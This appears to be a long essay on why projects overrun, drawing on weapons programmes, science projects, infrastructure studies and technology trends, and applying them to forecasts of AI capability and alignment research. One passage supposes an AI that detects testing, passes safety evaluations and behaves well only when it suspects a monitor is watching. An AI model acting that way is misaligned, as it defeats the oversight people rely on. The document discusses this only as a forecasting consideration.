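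A forecaster can't work out a programme's delay from its cost overrun. Government Executive's *Money and Time* (2006) lists programmes with large cost increases. The development cost of one helicopter upgrade on the list had grown by 151%, but its schedule had grown by only 25%. For the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier, the figures were 61% and 70%.

For AI dates, the time ratios suggest lengthening a development schedule by a quarter to a half, with a moderate tail of longer delays. A five-year plan would then take roughly six to seven and a half years. Applying the early cost ratios instead would extend it to twelve years or more.

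### Where US programmes stand in 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the most expensive US weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took 132 months on average to do so. Another 17 that had not yet delivered expected to take 149 months.

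These durations include the time that planners originally expected to need, so they do not measure delay. Unfinished programmes are already expected to take longer than finished ones did, and the 149-month figure will probably rise. Among the 32 programmes that GAO examined most closely, two had officially postponed delivery by more than a year since the previous report. Eight others had postponed tests or production decisions without changing their delivery dates, which GAO regards as a sign that those dates are too optimistic. Six had no current delivery date, so the average excludes them.

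Cost estimates also mostly rose. Over one year, they went up for 46 programmes, went down for 16 and stayed the same for 10. If the estimates were calibrated forecasts of mean cost, the falls should have been large enough to offset the more frequent rises, but the rises totalled $122 billion and the falls $47 billion. A single year proves little, and some of the increase paid for extra ships, but the imbalance fits the bias that RAND found in completed programmes.

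GAO's findings on new technology are similar to those of Marshall and Meckling. The Pentagon has a fast route for programmes that should produce a prototype or working equipment within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 depended on immature technologies, meaning ones that nobody had yet shown to work in realistic conditions. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight have yet to show that their technologies work in such conditions. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

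GAO also lists three programmes that the Pentagon had cancelled or cut short, or was about to cancel. One was OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites. Development began around 2012, and Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026) gives the original delivery date as 2016. By 2016, costs had risen past the limits that Congress sets for major programmes.

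The Space Force accepted the software in July 2025, after granting waivers for some faults, and began testing it with the rest of the GPS network. The tests exposed extensive problems, and the Space Force ended the programme in April 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation*. By then OCX had taken more than three times as long to develop as planned. It had cost about $6.27 billion, compared with an earlier projection of $3.7 billion reported in DefenseScoop's *Space Force cancels OCX contract RTX* (2026), though GAO puts the cost at over $7 billion.

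The contractor, RTX, points out that it delivered the system in 2025. OCX would therefore be listed as nine years late in a database of contract deliveries, but would have no delivery date in one that tracked working systems.

### Research projects

Marshall and Meckling studied the step from tested ideas to useful equipment, such as building a jet aircraft. They deliberately excluded earlier research, such as inventing the jet engine or the transistor, but did not think it was any more predictable. They said they could easily list cases in which the best experts had failed to see what a new idea would lead to.

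Commercial development was expected to be more predictable than military development. Companies advance a technology only as far as the market will pay for, while the military often works close to the limit of what is possible. Military contractors also had a reason to quote low prices, because the government usually reimbursed their costs.

Companies may also look more accurate because they give up on failing projects sooner. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes leading firms that review the case for each product at least every six months and drop the failing ones before spending much on them. The projects they complete will have smaller overruns partly because the worst ones were dropped. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval, so the time that successful drugs took is a poor guide to a new candidate's chances.

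Some large science projects have finished later than planned and others earlier. In the late 1990s, planners of the James Webb Space Telescope hoped to launch it around 2007. By 2009, NASA planned to launch it in 2014 for about $5 billion. It launched in December 2021, more than seven years after the 2014 date and about fourteen years after the 2007 one, at nearly twice the cost planned in 2009. The telescope needed several new technologies, including a segmented mirror that unfolded in space and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, and engineers could not repair either one after launch.

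The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early and under budget, for a time ratio of about 0.83. Sequencing machines improved greatly during the project, and a private competitor, Celera, pushed the public laboratories to speed up. Laboratories could also sequence different stretches of DNA at the same time, so a delay in one did not stop the others.

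Even this success depended on what counted as finished. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read, and researchers did not publish a complete version until 2022. If finishing meant sequencing the whole genome, the project took more than twice as long as planned.

Two famous projects are too few to show how often research finishes early, but they suggest that it helps to have a measurable goal, work that many teams can do in parallel, and tools that keep getting cheaper. The Webb telescope also had a clear goal, but one failed part could have ruined the whole mission.

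### Programmes that never deliver

A programme that never delivers has no time ratio, so the averages for weapons, like those for IT projects, usually describe only the survivors.

Suppose ten programmes each plan to take five years. Seven deliver after six years, one delivers after ten, and the sponsors cancel the other two after twelve. The eight that delivered took 6.5 years on average, or 1.3 times the planned time, and all finished within twice the planned time. But a similar programme just starting has only an 80% chance of finishing within twice the planned time, and a 20% chance of never finishing.

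The gap in the real data may be about as large. Jones and colleagues excluded 26 terminated programmes, and their analysis of time covered 120. If all 26 belonged in that analysis, 18% of the programmes would have no delivery date, so no allowance for delay would cover 90% of them. The true share is uncertain because some of the 26 may have lacked the dates needed for inclusion anyway.

Statisticians can partly correct for cancellations by recording a cancelled programme as "not finished after twelve years" instead of dropping it. The usual methods then assume that the programme would have had the same prospects as those that continued. That assumption is too optimistic for programmes like OCX, which the Space Force ended because it had little confidence that the system would be ready in time.

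Some programmes also produce a lot of equipment that is unsuitable for its users. The US Army has worked on augmented-reality headsets for soldiers for eight years, across three efforts. It received nearly 10,000 of them, and GAO reports that they will go into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs.

Programmes are sometimes cancelled because the need for a weapon disappears while engineers are still working on it, rather than because of a technical failure. Marshall and Meckling recall that the United States was developing long-range missiles with air-breathing engines when hydrogen warheads made ballistic missiles far more useful. An alignment method could become obsolete in the same way if developers moved to a kind of AI it did not work on.

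### When nobody has specified the goal

All of these programmes started with a clearer definition of success than much of alignment research has. Cargo aircraft are the weakest comparison, because their builders knew both the goal and the method. The missiles of the 1950s are a closer comparison because their designers lacked some of the technology, but they still knew the required range and payload and could test for both.

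The Webb telescope resembles a large, well-defined alignment project, such as building and validating a particular monitoring system. The Human Genome Project resembles alignment work that researchers can divide up and measure, such as checking a model's behaviour across thousands of known situations. Drug development resembles alignment research because researchers know what a successful drug must do but not whether any of their candidates will do it.

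The search for a still-unknown way to make very capable AIs trustworthy is probably most like inventing the transistor. An overrun ratio is hardest to calculate for this kind of work, since the researchers may have no estimate at the start and no agreed end point. Marshall and Meckling complained about a similar vagueness in weapons proposals that called a design "technically feasible" without giving a cost or a date. Knowing only that physics allows a design doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund it, and nobody can check the phrase if it means more than that.

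The weapons record is a reason to expect delays in research of this kind, and longer delays when the work is more novel. Weapons programmes typically take 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as planned, but that multiplier cannot be carried over, because it applies to programmes with a specification, a budget and a date, and mostly to those that delivered. When nobody has specified the goal, a forecast also needs a separate probability that the work never succeeds, which cannot be estimated from the averages for completed programmes.

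## Why plans run late more than they finish early

Past overruns are a useful guide to AI forecasts only if their causes also apply to AI research, and what delays a missile or a payroll system may not. People who worked on a late project can't reliably explain why it was late. In *Understanding Reasons for Errors in Software Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken interviewed staff at one software company, read the company's reports on 68 completed projects, and analysed the same projects statistically. The reasons they found depended on whom they asked, how they collected the data and which analysis they ran. Experiments that change one thing at a time and models that contain only one cause are better evidence.

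### Planners imagine the work going well

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar past projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named it in 1979, thought that planners focus on how they will do the task and neglect how long similar tasks took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this idea in five studies of university students. In the first, they telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

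| Prediction | Average days until submission | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual result | 55.5 | |

The students took on average 64% longer than their best estimates, even leaving out four who still had not finished two semesters later. Those estimates were much closer to their best-case dates than to their worst-case dates. About half the students missed their worst-case dates, so those dates were roughly median forecasts.

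Using the worst-case dates would have removed most of the bias without making the individual forecasts more accurate. The worst-case dates missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Most of the best estimates were about right or far too early, while the worst-case dates were too early in some cases and too late in others.

To check whether the students had given early dates to impress the interviewer, Buehler and colleagues asked another 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within a week. They told some of these students that their predictions would be compared with the results, but this made no difference. For academic tasks, students predicted 5.8 days and took 10.7. On average, they were 74% certain of finishing on time, but only 37% did.

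In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3% problems that might come up, and 1% past problems.

The fourth study tested whether neglecting the past causes the bias. In it, 123 students received a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer logged when they finished. One group just predicted when they would finish. Another group, before predicting, recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group recalled this too, and also described how they might plausibly finish this assignment at their usual time.

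| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Remembering past lateness did not help until students applied it to the task at hand. The third group had to remember the past and also imagine a slower course of events, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. As with the theses, removing the bias barely changed the size of the typical error, which was just under two days.

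Other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. Their average prediction was 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too pessimistic, while the students doing the work had been 1.3 days too optimistic. This matters for AI because many forecasters are not building the systems whose arrival they predict. An outsider who knows that projects run late can easily overestimate the delay.

Essays and computer exercises are very different from research programmes, but according to *Backward planning*, later studies found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Working in a team may make it worse. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people who estimated times as a group thought more about their strengths, such as their team-mates' apparent ability. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites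 evidence that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. The incentives at an AI company in a race are closer to being paid to finish quickly.

### Steps missing from the plan

Planners can only add up the steps they have thought of. Forgetting a step always shortens the total, and planners seldom list enough unnecessary steps to compensate. If a plan lists ten steps of equal length and leaves out three more of the same length, the project will take 30% longer than planned even if every estimate is perfect.

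Some omissions are easy to prevent. InfoQ, a software news site, recommends keeping checklists of easily forgotten activities and records of how much effort went into unplanned work on past projects, but says many companies use neither.

Researchers can isolate this cause by asking people to break a task into smaller steps before estimating it. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, describes experiments by Kruger and Evans (2004) in which this lengthened estimates and reduced the planning fallacy. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, tried something similar by randomly assigning online workers to one of two surveys, and found no such benefit. Huang's study alone does not overturn the earlier experiments, but the method may be less dependable than they suggest.

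People can list only the steps they know about. An alignment team might discover halfway through a project that its test for hidden goals gives the wrong answer on larger models, and that it needs a new test before it can continue. A checklist from an earlier project would not have included developing a new test.

### Delays have more room than savings

Project durations are skewed to the right because delays have no upper limit. A planner who quotes the most common duration will therefore be late more than half the time.

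Early estimates for Swedish roads and railways also seem to have been close to the most common cost, which is roughly what a project costs if nothing unusual happens. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 projects through successive national investment plans. A project's estimated cost, adjusted for construction prices, rose by almost 60% on average between its first inclusion in a plan and the point when it was ready for construction. But half of the projects rose by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero.

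Estimates were much more accurate once projects were ready to start. For 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was 4% above the estimate on average, and the median difference was 1%. Eliasson argues that the calculation methods can't explain the earlier increases, because a method that was always too low would have produced low estimates at this stage too. The earlier estimates were too low because they were made before the projects' designs were settled.

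Errors that multiply make the worst overruns even longer. The length of a research project might be the product of the number of experiments, the time each attempt takes, and the number of attempts each experiment needs. Suppose each of these is equally likely to be 1.5 times its estimate or the estimate divided by 1.5. A project estimated at ten months then takes almost 34 months if all three go badly and about three months if all three go well. The average is 12.7 months, even though good and bad luck are equally likely and equally large in proportion.

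When many independent errors multiply, the duration becomes roughly lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and sums of many independent errors tend towards a bell curve. Little's software schedules had about this shape, which is consistent with multiplying errors, but other processes can produce a similar curve.

Rework has a more one-sided effect. If a team allows three months for one round of building and testing, and each round has a 60% chance of passing, the work will take five months on average (1/0.6 rounds). It has a 40% chance of needing a second round and a 16% chance of needing a third, but it can't take less than one. The evidence on rework comes mostly from case histories, such as that of OCX, the GPS control system whose worst faults emerged in late tests.

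Projects also tend to use up any time or money they save, so good luck does less to make them finish early or under budget than bad luck does to make them late or over budget. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, students with an outside deadline had 12.9 days on average, expected to finish in 5.9, and took 11.0. Eliasson describes Swedish project managers who treat the first cost estimate as a budget, so they have little reason to look for a cheaper design while they are below it. The people who would benefit from an addition to a project support it, but nobody argues for the unnamed project that could have used the money. Landowners and local councils can also demand extras, because they know that the government almost never cancels a project.

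### Faults that spread between components

A planner who estimates each component separately may miss the cost of a fault in one component that forces changes in others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues built a simulation to test whether such faults could produce the fat tail in IT costs.

They simulated systems of 300 components, each of which should have cost one unit. The links between components were very uneven: 148 components had none, 150 had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one component chosen at random overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount in that range equally likely. All the components linked to it then overran by the same amount, followed by the components linked to those, until there were no more linked components to affect.

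If the fault had stayed where it started, no system could have cost more than 580 units, or 1.9 times its budget. But the fault spread, and some systems cost far more. The largest overruns fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects. So links between components can produce a fat tail even when the original faults don't have one. This would also be consistent with the good record of solar farms, whose panels barely depend on each other.

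Comparing only the exponents makes the simulation look closer to real projects than it is. The simulated tail starts at a ratio of about 29, which requires a fault to reach at least 30 components, while the real tail starts at a ratio of 2. The power law also only narrowly passed its statistical test (p = 0.07). In the simulation, faults spread at full strength and nobody repairs them. The upper limit of 280 comes from the worst overrun of an entire real project.

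Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers' efforts to contain overruns may achieve little, since their simulation left out such efforts and still produced results much like those of real projects. That doesn't follow, because they chose how large the simulated faults would be.

### Choosing the most optimistic estimate

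Overruns can occur even if every planner is honest and unbiased, because clients prefer projects with low estimates. Suppose a job will cost $100 million whoever does it, and ten contractors estimate the cost. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest estimate will average about $69 million, so a client who accepts it and pays the real cost should expect an overrun of about 45%. Economists call this the winner's curse.

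Eliasson and Fosgerau proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that the same thing happens whenever better-looking projects are more likely to go ahead. To see how large the effect might be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors that averaged zero, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios.

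When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects went about 15% over budget on average. When it was 50%, they went about 30% over. Tougher competition made the problem worse. With errors of 40% and only one project in ten selected, the planners had underestimated costs by almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 studies of real transport projects ranged from zero to 50%, so selection could account for most of them. But nobody knows how large the errors were in the rejected proposals, so this doesn't prove that selection caused most of the overruns.

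Eliasson and Fosgerau show that a client who responds to this bias by demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs makes it worse, because a project then needs a larger lucky error to qualify. Choosing projects by estimate is still worthwhile, as the selected projects were much better on average than a random selection would have been.

Similarly, if funders choose the alignment proposals that promise the most in the least time, the chosen projects will tend to fall short of those promises, even if applicants as a whole were well calibrated.

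### Deliberate understatement

Some planners know their estimates are too low. Researchers writing in ENR, a construction magazine, compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for misleading forecasts of large projects, and found that the political ones fitted best. One traffic forecaster told them that ministers press their advisers, who press the consultants, until the forecasts get "talked up". The researchers also argued that honest mistakes could not plausibly explain the overruns, because they had stayed high for 70 years.

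The interviews are good evidence that deception happens. The 70-year record of overruns is much weaker evidence, because selection would produce the same bias in every generation of forecasters even if they were honest. Eliasson and Fosgerau think deception occurs and object only to inferring it from the overruns.

The disagreement about causes is partly a disagreement about remedies. In their reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg and colleagues call behavioural bias the root cause of overruns and reject explanations based on changes in scope or on complexity, so they recommend correcting estimates using the record of similar projects. Eliasson replies that nobody knows how much optimism contributes, and that adding the same percentage to every project leaves their ranking unchanged. Eliasson thinks it would be better to investigate more projects than the government can build and cancel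 the ones that turn out badly.

Sweden provides a test of how much deception contributes to cost overruns. The agency that plans and builds its roads and railways is funded by a national grant that doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. It has little to gain from understating costs, yet its early estimates still rose by almost 60%. The test isn't perfect, because the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail, which gives outside promoters a chance to understate the cost. But together with the student experiments, the Swedish case suggests that large overruns can happen without dishonesty.

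### When every part must finish

Even a planner with none of these problems can be badly wrong about a project with several parts. Suppose five independent efforts each have a lognormal duration with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that any one of them finishes within t years is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

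If the project needs all five, the chance that it is complete by year t is F(t)^5. The median is the time at which this equals one half, so F(t) must be 0.5^(1/5), or 0.871. That is 1.13 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, which gives

t = 4 × e^(0.5 × 1.13) ≈ 7.0 years.

If the first effort to finish is enough, the chance of success by year t is 1 − (1 − F(t))^5. This equals one half when F(t) is 0.129, which is 1.13 standard deviations below the middle:

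t = 4 × e^(−0.5 × 1.13) ≈ 2.3 years.

After four years, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five efforts have finished and a 31 in 32 chance that at least one has. With ten efforts, the median time would be 8.5 years for all of them to finish and 1.9 years for the first. The error comes from assuming that the whole project will take as long as a typical effort, not from misjudging any single effort.

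The calculation assumes that the efforts are independent, but a shortage of chips or a mistaken theory could delay all of them at once. To allow for this, let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of any two durations, and write each duration as

ln T = ln 4 + 0.5 × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E).

C is a standard normal variable that all five efforts share, and each effort has its own E, also standard normal. Each effort still has a median of 4 years, but the gap between the two cases shrinks as ρ rises.

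| Correlation ρ | Median if all five must finish | Median if the first is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 6.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.8 | 5.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |

### Which causes apply to AI

A dangerous capability may arrive as soon as one of several developers or methods succeeds, while a safe outcome may require several safeguards to work and every leading developer to use them. If so, dangerous capabilities would tend to arrive earlier than a forecast for any single effort suggests, and safety would tend to arrive later, both of which are bad for people planning safeguards.

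One objection is that capability projects also need many parts, including chips, electricity, data and training methods. If each of five developers needs three parts, and every part follows the same distribution as before, the median time for the first developer to complete all three is about 4.0 years, so the advantage of having five competitors disappears.

Another objection is that safeguards can substitute for one another. For example, a monitor might catch bad behaviour that training failed to remove. If each of the five developers needs only one working safeguard out of three, the median time until all five have one is also about 4.0 years. Applying both objections removes the entire gap in this example.

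They probably don't remove it in practice, because safeguards often share weaknesses. An AI that can recognise when people are testing it might pass its safety evaluations and also behave well whenever it suspects a monitor is watching. Monitoring would then be a less useful backup to the evaluations than the calculation assumes. On the capability side, the leading developers also use similar chips and methods, so having many competitors brings the date forward less than it would if they were independent.

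Forecasters also risk counting competition twice. A trend in the best AI available at each date already follows whichever developer is ahead, so a forecaster who extends that trend should not then move the predicted date earlier because there are several developers.

The table shows how each cause applies to a capability forecast made by extending a trend and to an alignment forecast made by adding up the steps of a plan. The right-hand column also mostly applies to a capability date taken from a developer's own plan.

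| Cause | Trend-based forecast of capabilities | Plan-based forecast of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Weak, since outsiders can be too pessimistic | Strong when a team sets its own dates |
| Omitted steps | Mostly included in the measured rate | Strong, because researchers don't yet know all the steps |
| No upper limit on delay | Long right tail | Long right tail, and the work may never succeed |
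| Multiplying errors | Widen the range in both directions | Widen the range, mostly towards late dates |
| Rework | Included if it stays as common as before | Strong if problems appear only in late tests |
| Spreading faults | Limited if other developers can continue | Strong if several methods rely on one assumption |
| Choosing optimistic estimates | Weak, because the trend uses results | Strong when funders choose between proposals |
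| Deliberate understatement | Weak, unless companies' claims enter the data | Possible when researchers compete for money |
| How many parts must finish | Earlier if one developer is enough, though the trend may already include this | Later if every safeguard and developer is necessary, less so if safeguards can substitute |

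## Why forecasts from trends can err in either direction

The measured rate in a trend-based forecast includes the effects of past setbacks and lucky discoveries. Suppose that over the past four years an unforeseen problem delayed engineers by six months and an unforeseen discovery saved them four months. Extending the rate measured over those years allows for similar surprises, even if the forecaster can't name them. A planner who listed the steps at the start would have left out both events.

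This only helps if past rates of progress are a good guide to future ones, which researchers can check for technologies with long records.

### Progress as a random walk

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, a pattern now called Moore's law. The costs of many other technologies also fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage varies a great deal between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model these costs as a random walk with drift:

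y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term, n_t, is a random shock with standard deviation K that is as likely to be good as bad. For solar modules, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. Their cost therefore falls by about 10% in an average year, but rises by about 5% in a year that is one standard deviation worse than average.

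Shocks are permanent in this model. After a bad year, the cost resumes its usual decline from the new, higher level and does not return to the old trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that this assumption gave more accurate forecasts, on average, than assuming that costs return to a fixed line.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the past m years and extend it. The forecast can go wrong because the estimated rate differs from the true one, or because new shocks accumulate. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

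K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from the error in the rate. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of past changes | With 16 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, error in the estimated rate of change matters more than future shocks. This applies to a forecaster who uses a few years of AI data to predict the next decade.

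In practice, good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this roughly doubles the variance, which makes the typical error about 40% larger.

The ranges of trend forecasts are wide even for a technology with a long record. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. They gave a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

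### How the model did on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the records of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. From each year in the records, they forecast later years using only the five most recent yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Forecasts of up to 11 years ahead had no statistically significant bias in either direction. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this. The errors grew with time about as fast as the model predicts, and there was little evidence of fat tails. This is very different from the record of weapons programmes, which typically took at least a quarter longer than planned, and from the costs of IT projects.

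The test probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. This may have removed cases in which early progress stalled, which a forecaster at the time could not have identified in advance. The results apply to technologies that are clearly improving, but Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation.

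Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. On average, the size of a typical shock, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. By this formula, a typical shock equals about a year of progress for a technology with a rate of 0.1, and about ten months for one with a rate of 0.5. Rapid progress therefore makes it much harder to predict how good a technology will be in a given year, but not much harder to predict when it will reach a given level.

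Checking a trend forecast against a second trend method is less informative than it seems. Wright's law, for example, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, with cost falling by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with extrapolating cost over time and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If both methods give the same date, they may well both be wrong in the same direction.

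### Solar power got cheaper than the experts projected

Forecasters who rely on judgement about obstacles can be much too pessimistic. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost fell by 15% a year. The table shows what these rates imply over the decade, alongside the long-run trend in the price of solar modules.

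| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% |
| 10% (long-run trend for modules) | 35% |
| 15% (actual) | 20% |

The average projection for the 2020 cost was almost four times too high. Extending the trend would also have been too pessimistic, but by much less. The comparison is approximate because modules are only part of an installed system. Way and colleagues also mention a published forecast from 2010 that used Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection from these models or from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.

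Many of the models used Wright's law, but the modellers also limited how fast solar power could spread and set floors on its cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist, and they note that these limits always make the projections more pessimistic. The modellers called their results projections under particular policies, not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the models, but it does not justify using them to predict costs.

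Experts have made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of its cost in the United States were about three times too low for several decades. Actual costs generally rose over the period, so forecasters could at least have seen from the trend that nuclear power was not getting cheaper.

### Symmetric rates give skewed dates

Even if progress is equally likely to be faster or slower than expected, the arrival date is skewed, because time equals distance divided by rate. Suppose a capability milestone is 12 doublings away, and progress is equally likely to run at one, two or three doublings a year. The milestone would then arrive in 12, six or four years, so the slow rate would delay it by six years relative to the middle rate, while the fast rate would bring it forward by only two.

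| Doublings per year | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 |

The middle rate of progress puts the milestone six years away. The fast rate brings it forward by two years, and the slow rate, which is equally likely, delays it by six. The median is six years and the mean is 7.3. A developer could count the delay as the bad surprise and say that it is larger than the good one. For someone preparing safeguards, the bad surprise is the one-in-three chance that the milestone arrives in four years, and the later mean doesn't reduce that chance.

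The skew depends on how uncertain the rate is. If the rate is between 1.8 and 2.2 doublings a year, the milestone arrives in 5.5 to 6.7 years, a range almost symmetric around six. Any chance that progress stops for good makes the mean arrival time infinite, and therefore useless. If that outcome has a 10% chance in the example, and the three rates split the other 90% equally, the median is still six years.

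Uncertainty about the rate is a reason to lengthen the late tail of a forecast and move its mean later, but not to move its median.

### Blockers and accelerants

Some forecasters nevertheless add time to AI forecasts for unknown obstacles. *AI Timelines* is a dialogue between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose median forecasts for when AI could do almost all remote work ranged from 4 to 40 years away. Commenters on the dialogue argued about this practice, and one admitted to adding extra time when extrapolating AI capabilities from computing power. The discussion referred to Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account.

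Another commenter replied that unknown factors should spread a forecast in both directions, because there may be unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers, and that many people mistakenly add probability only to later dates. The first commenter answered that the unknowns had mostly been blockers in civil engineering and in bringing consumer products to market, but agreed that they seemed more balanced, or even tilted towards accelerants, for Moore's law and solar panels. The reply was that the engineering experience was just the planning fallacy, which is a fault in how people forecast rather than a fact about the world.

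The forecasting method explains the errors in trend forecasts but only partly explains those in project estimates. Planners estimate the cost of both solar farms and nuclear plants by adding up the parts, yet on average solar farms finish on budget while nuclear plants cost more than twice their estimates. The work itself also matters, because a fault in one part of a nuclear plant can hold up everything else. A whole field can drop a method that fails and copy one that works, so it benefits more from lucky discoveries than a single project does.

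Forecasters who add extra delay for ordinary obstacles also count them twice, because those obstacles have already slowed the measured rate of progress. Forecasters can reasonably allow for surprises unlike any in the record, but doing so should make both early and late dates more likely, unless they have a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

### Underestimating one's own ability to solve problems

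The economist Albert Hirschman thought that even single projects had hidden advantages. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) describes a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that got about 85% of its raw material from local bamboo. In the mill's seventh year the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, organised the collection of bamboo from villages across the country, and began researching other fast-growing plants. The mill survived and might end up with a more reliable supply.

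Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own creativity, and that these two errors tend to cancel out. People would never start many worthwhile projects if they knew how hard the work would be, so it helps that a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties. For this to work, the difficulties have to appear after people have committed too much to give up.

Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested Hirschman's claim on 2,062 projects, whereas Hirschman had studied 11. The claim implies that benefits usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do, but costs averaged 1.39 times their estimates and benefits only 0.9 times. Only 327 projects had data on both, and in 80% of those the cost ratio was higher than the benefit ratio. Flyvbjerg also reports that Hirschman privately admitted emphasising unexpected successes. Flyvbjerg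 and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, conclude that Hirschman had described a special case.

Flyvbjerg measured benefits by first-year use, such as traffic on a new road. That measure would have missed both the bamboo crisis and the recovery, because they came years after the mill opened. He answers such criticism by saying that projects with low first-year use usually stay below their forecasts. For example, five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year.

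Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls the test a straw man because it ignores benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects and problem-solving. In Ika's sample of 161 projects funded by the World Bank, Hirschman's pattern was more common than the opposite. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, found Hirschman's pattern in 33% of the dams they studied and the opposite pattern in 21%. Overall, three-quarters of the dams did better than anticipated.

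The result seems to depend on how broadly researchers define success and which projects they study. But this dispute is about whether projects turn out to be worthwhile, not whether they finish on time. Two of Hirschman's own examples, an irrigation scheme in Peru and a pasture programme in Uruguay, had long delays before they produced something valuable. An alignment project with similar delays might produce a better method than its planners expected, but produce it too late.

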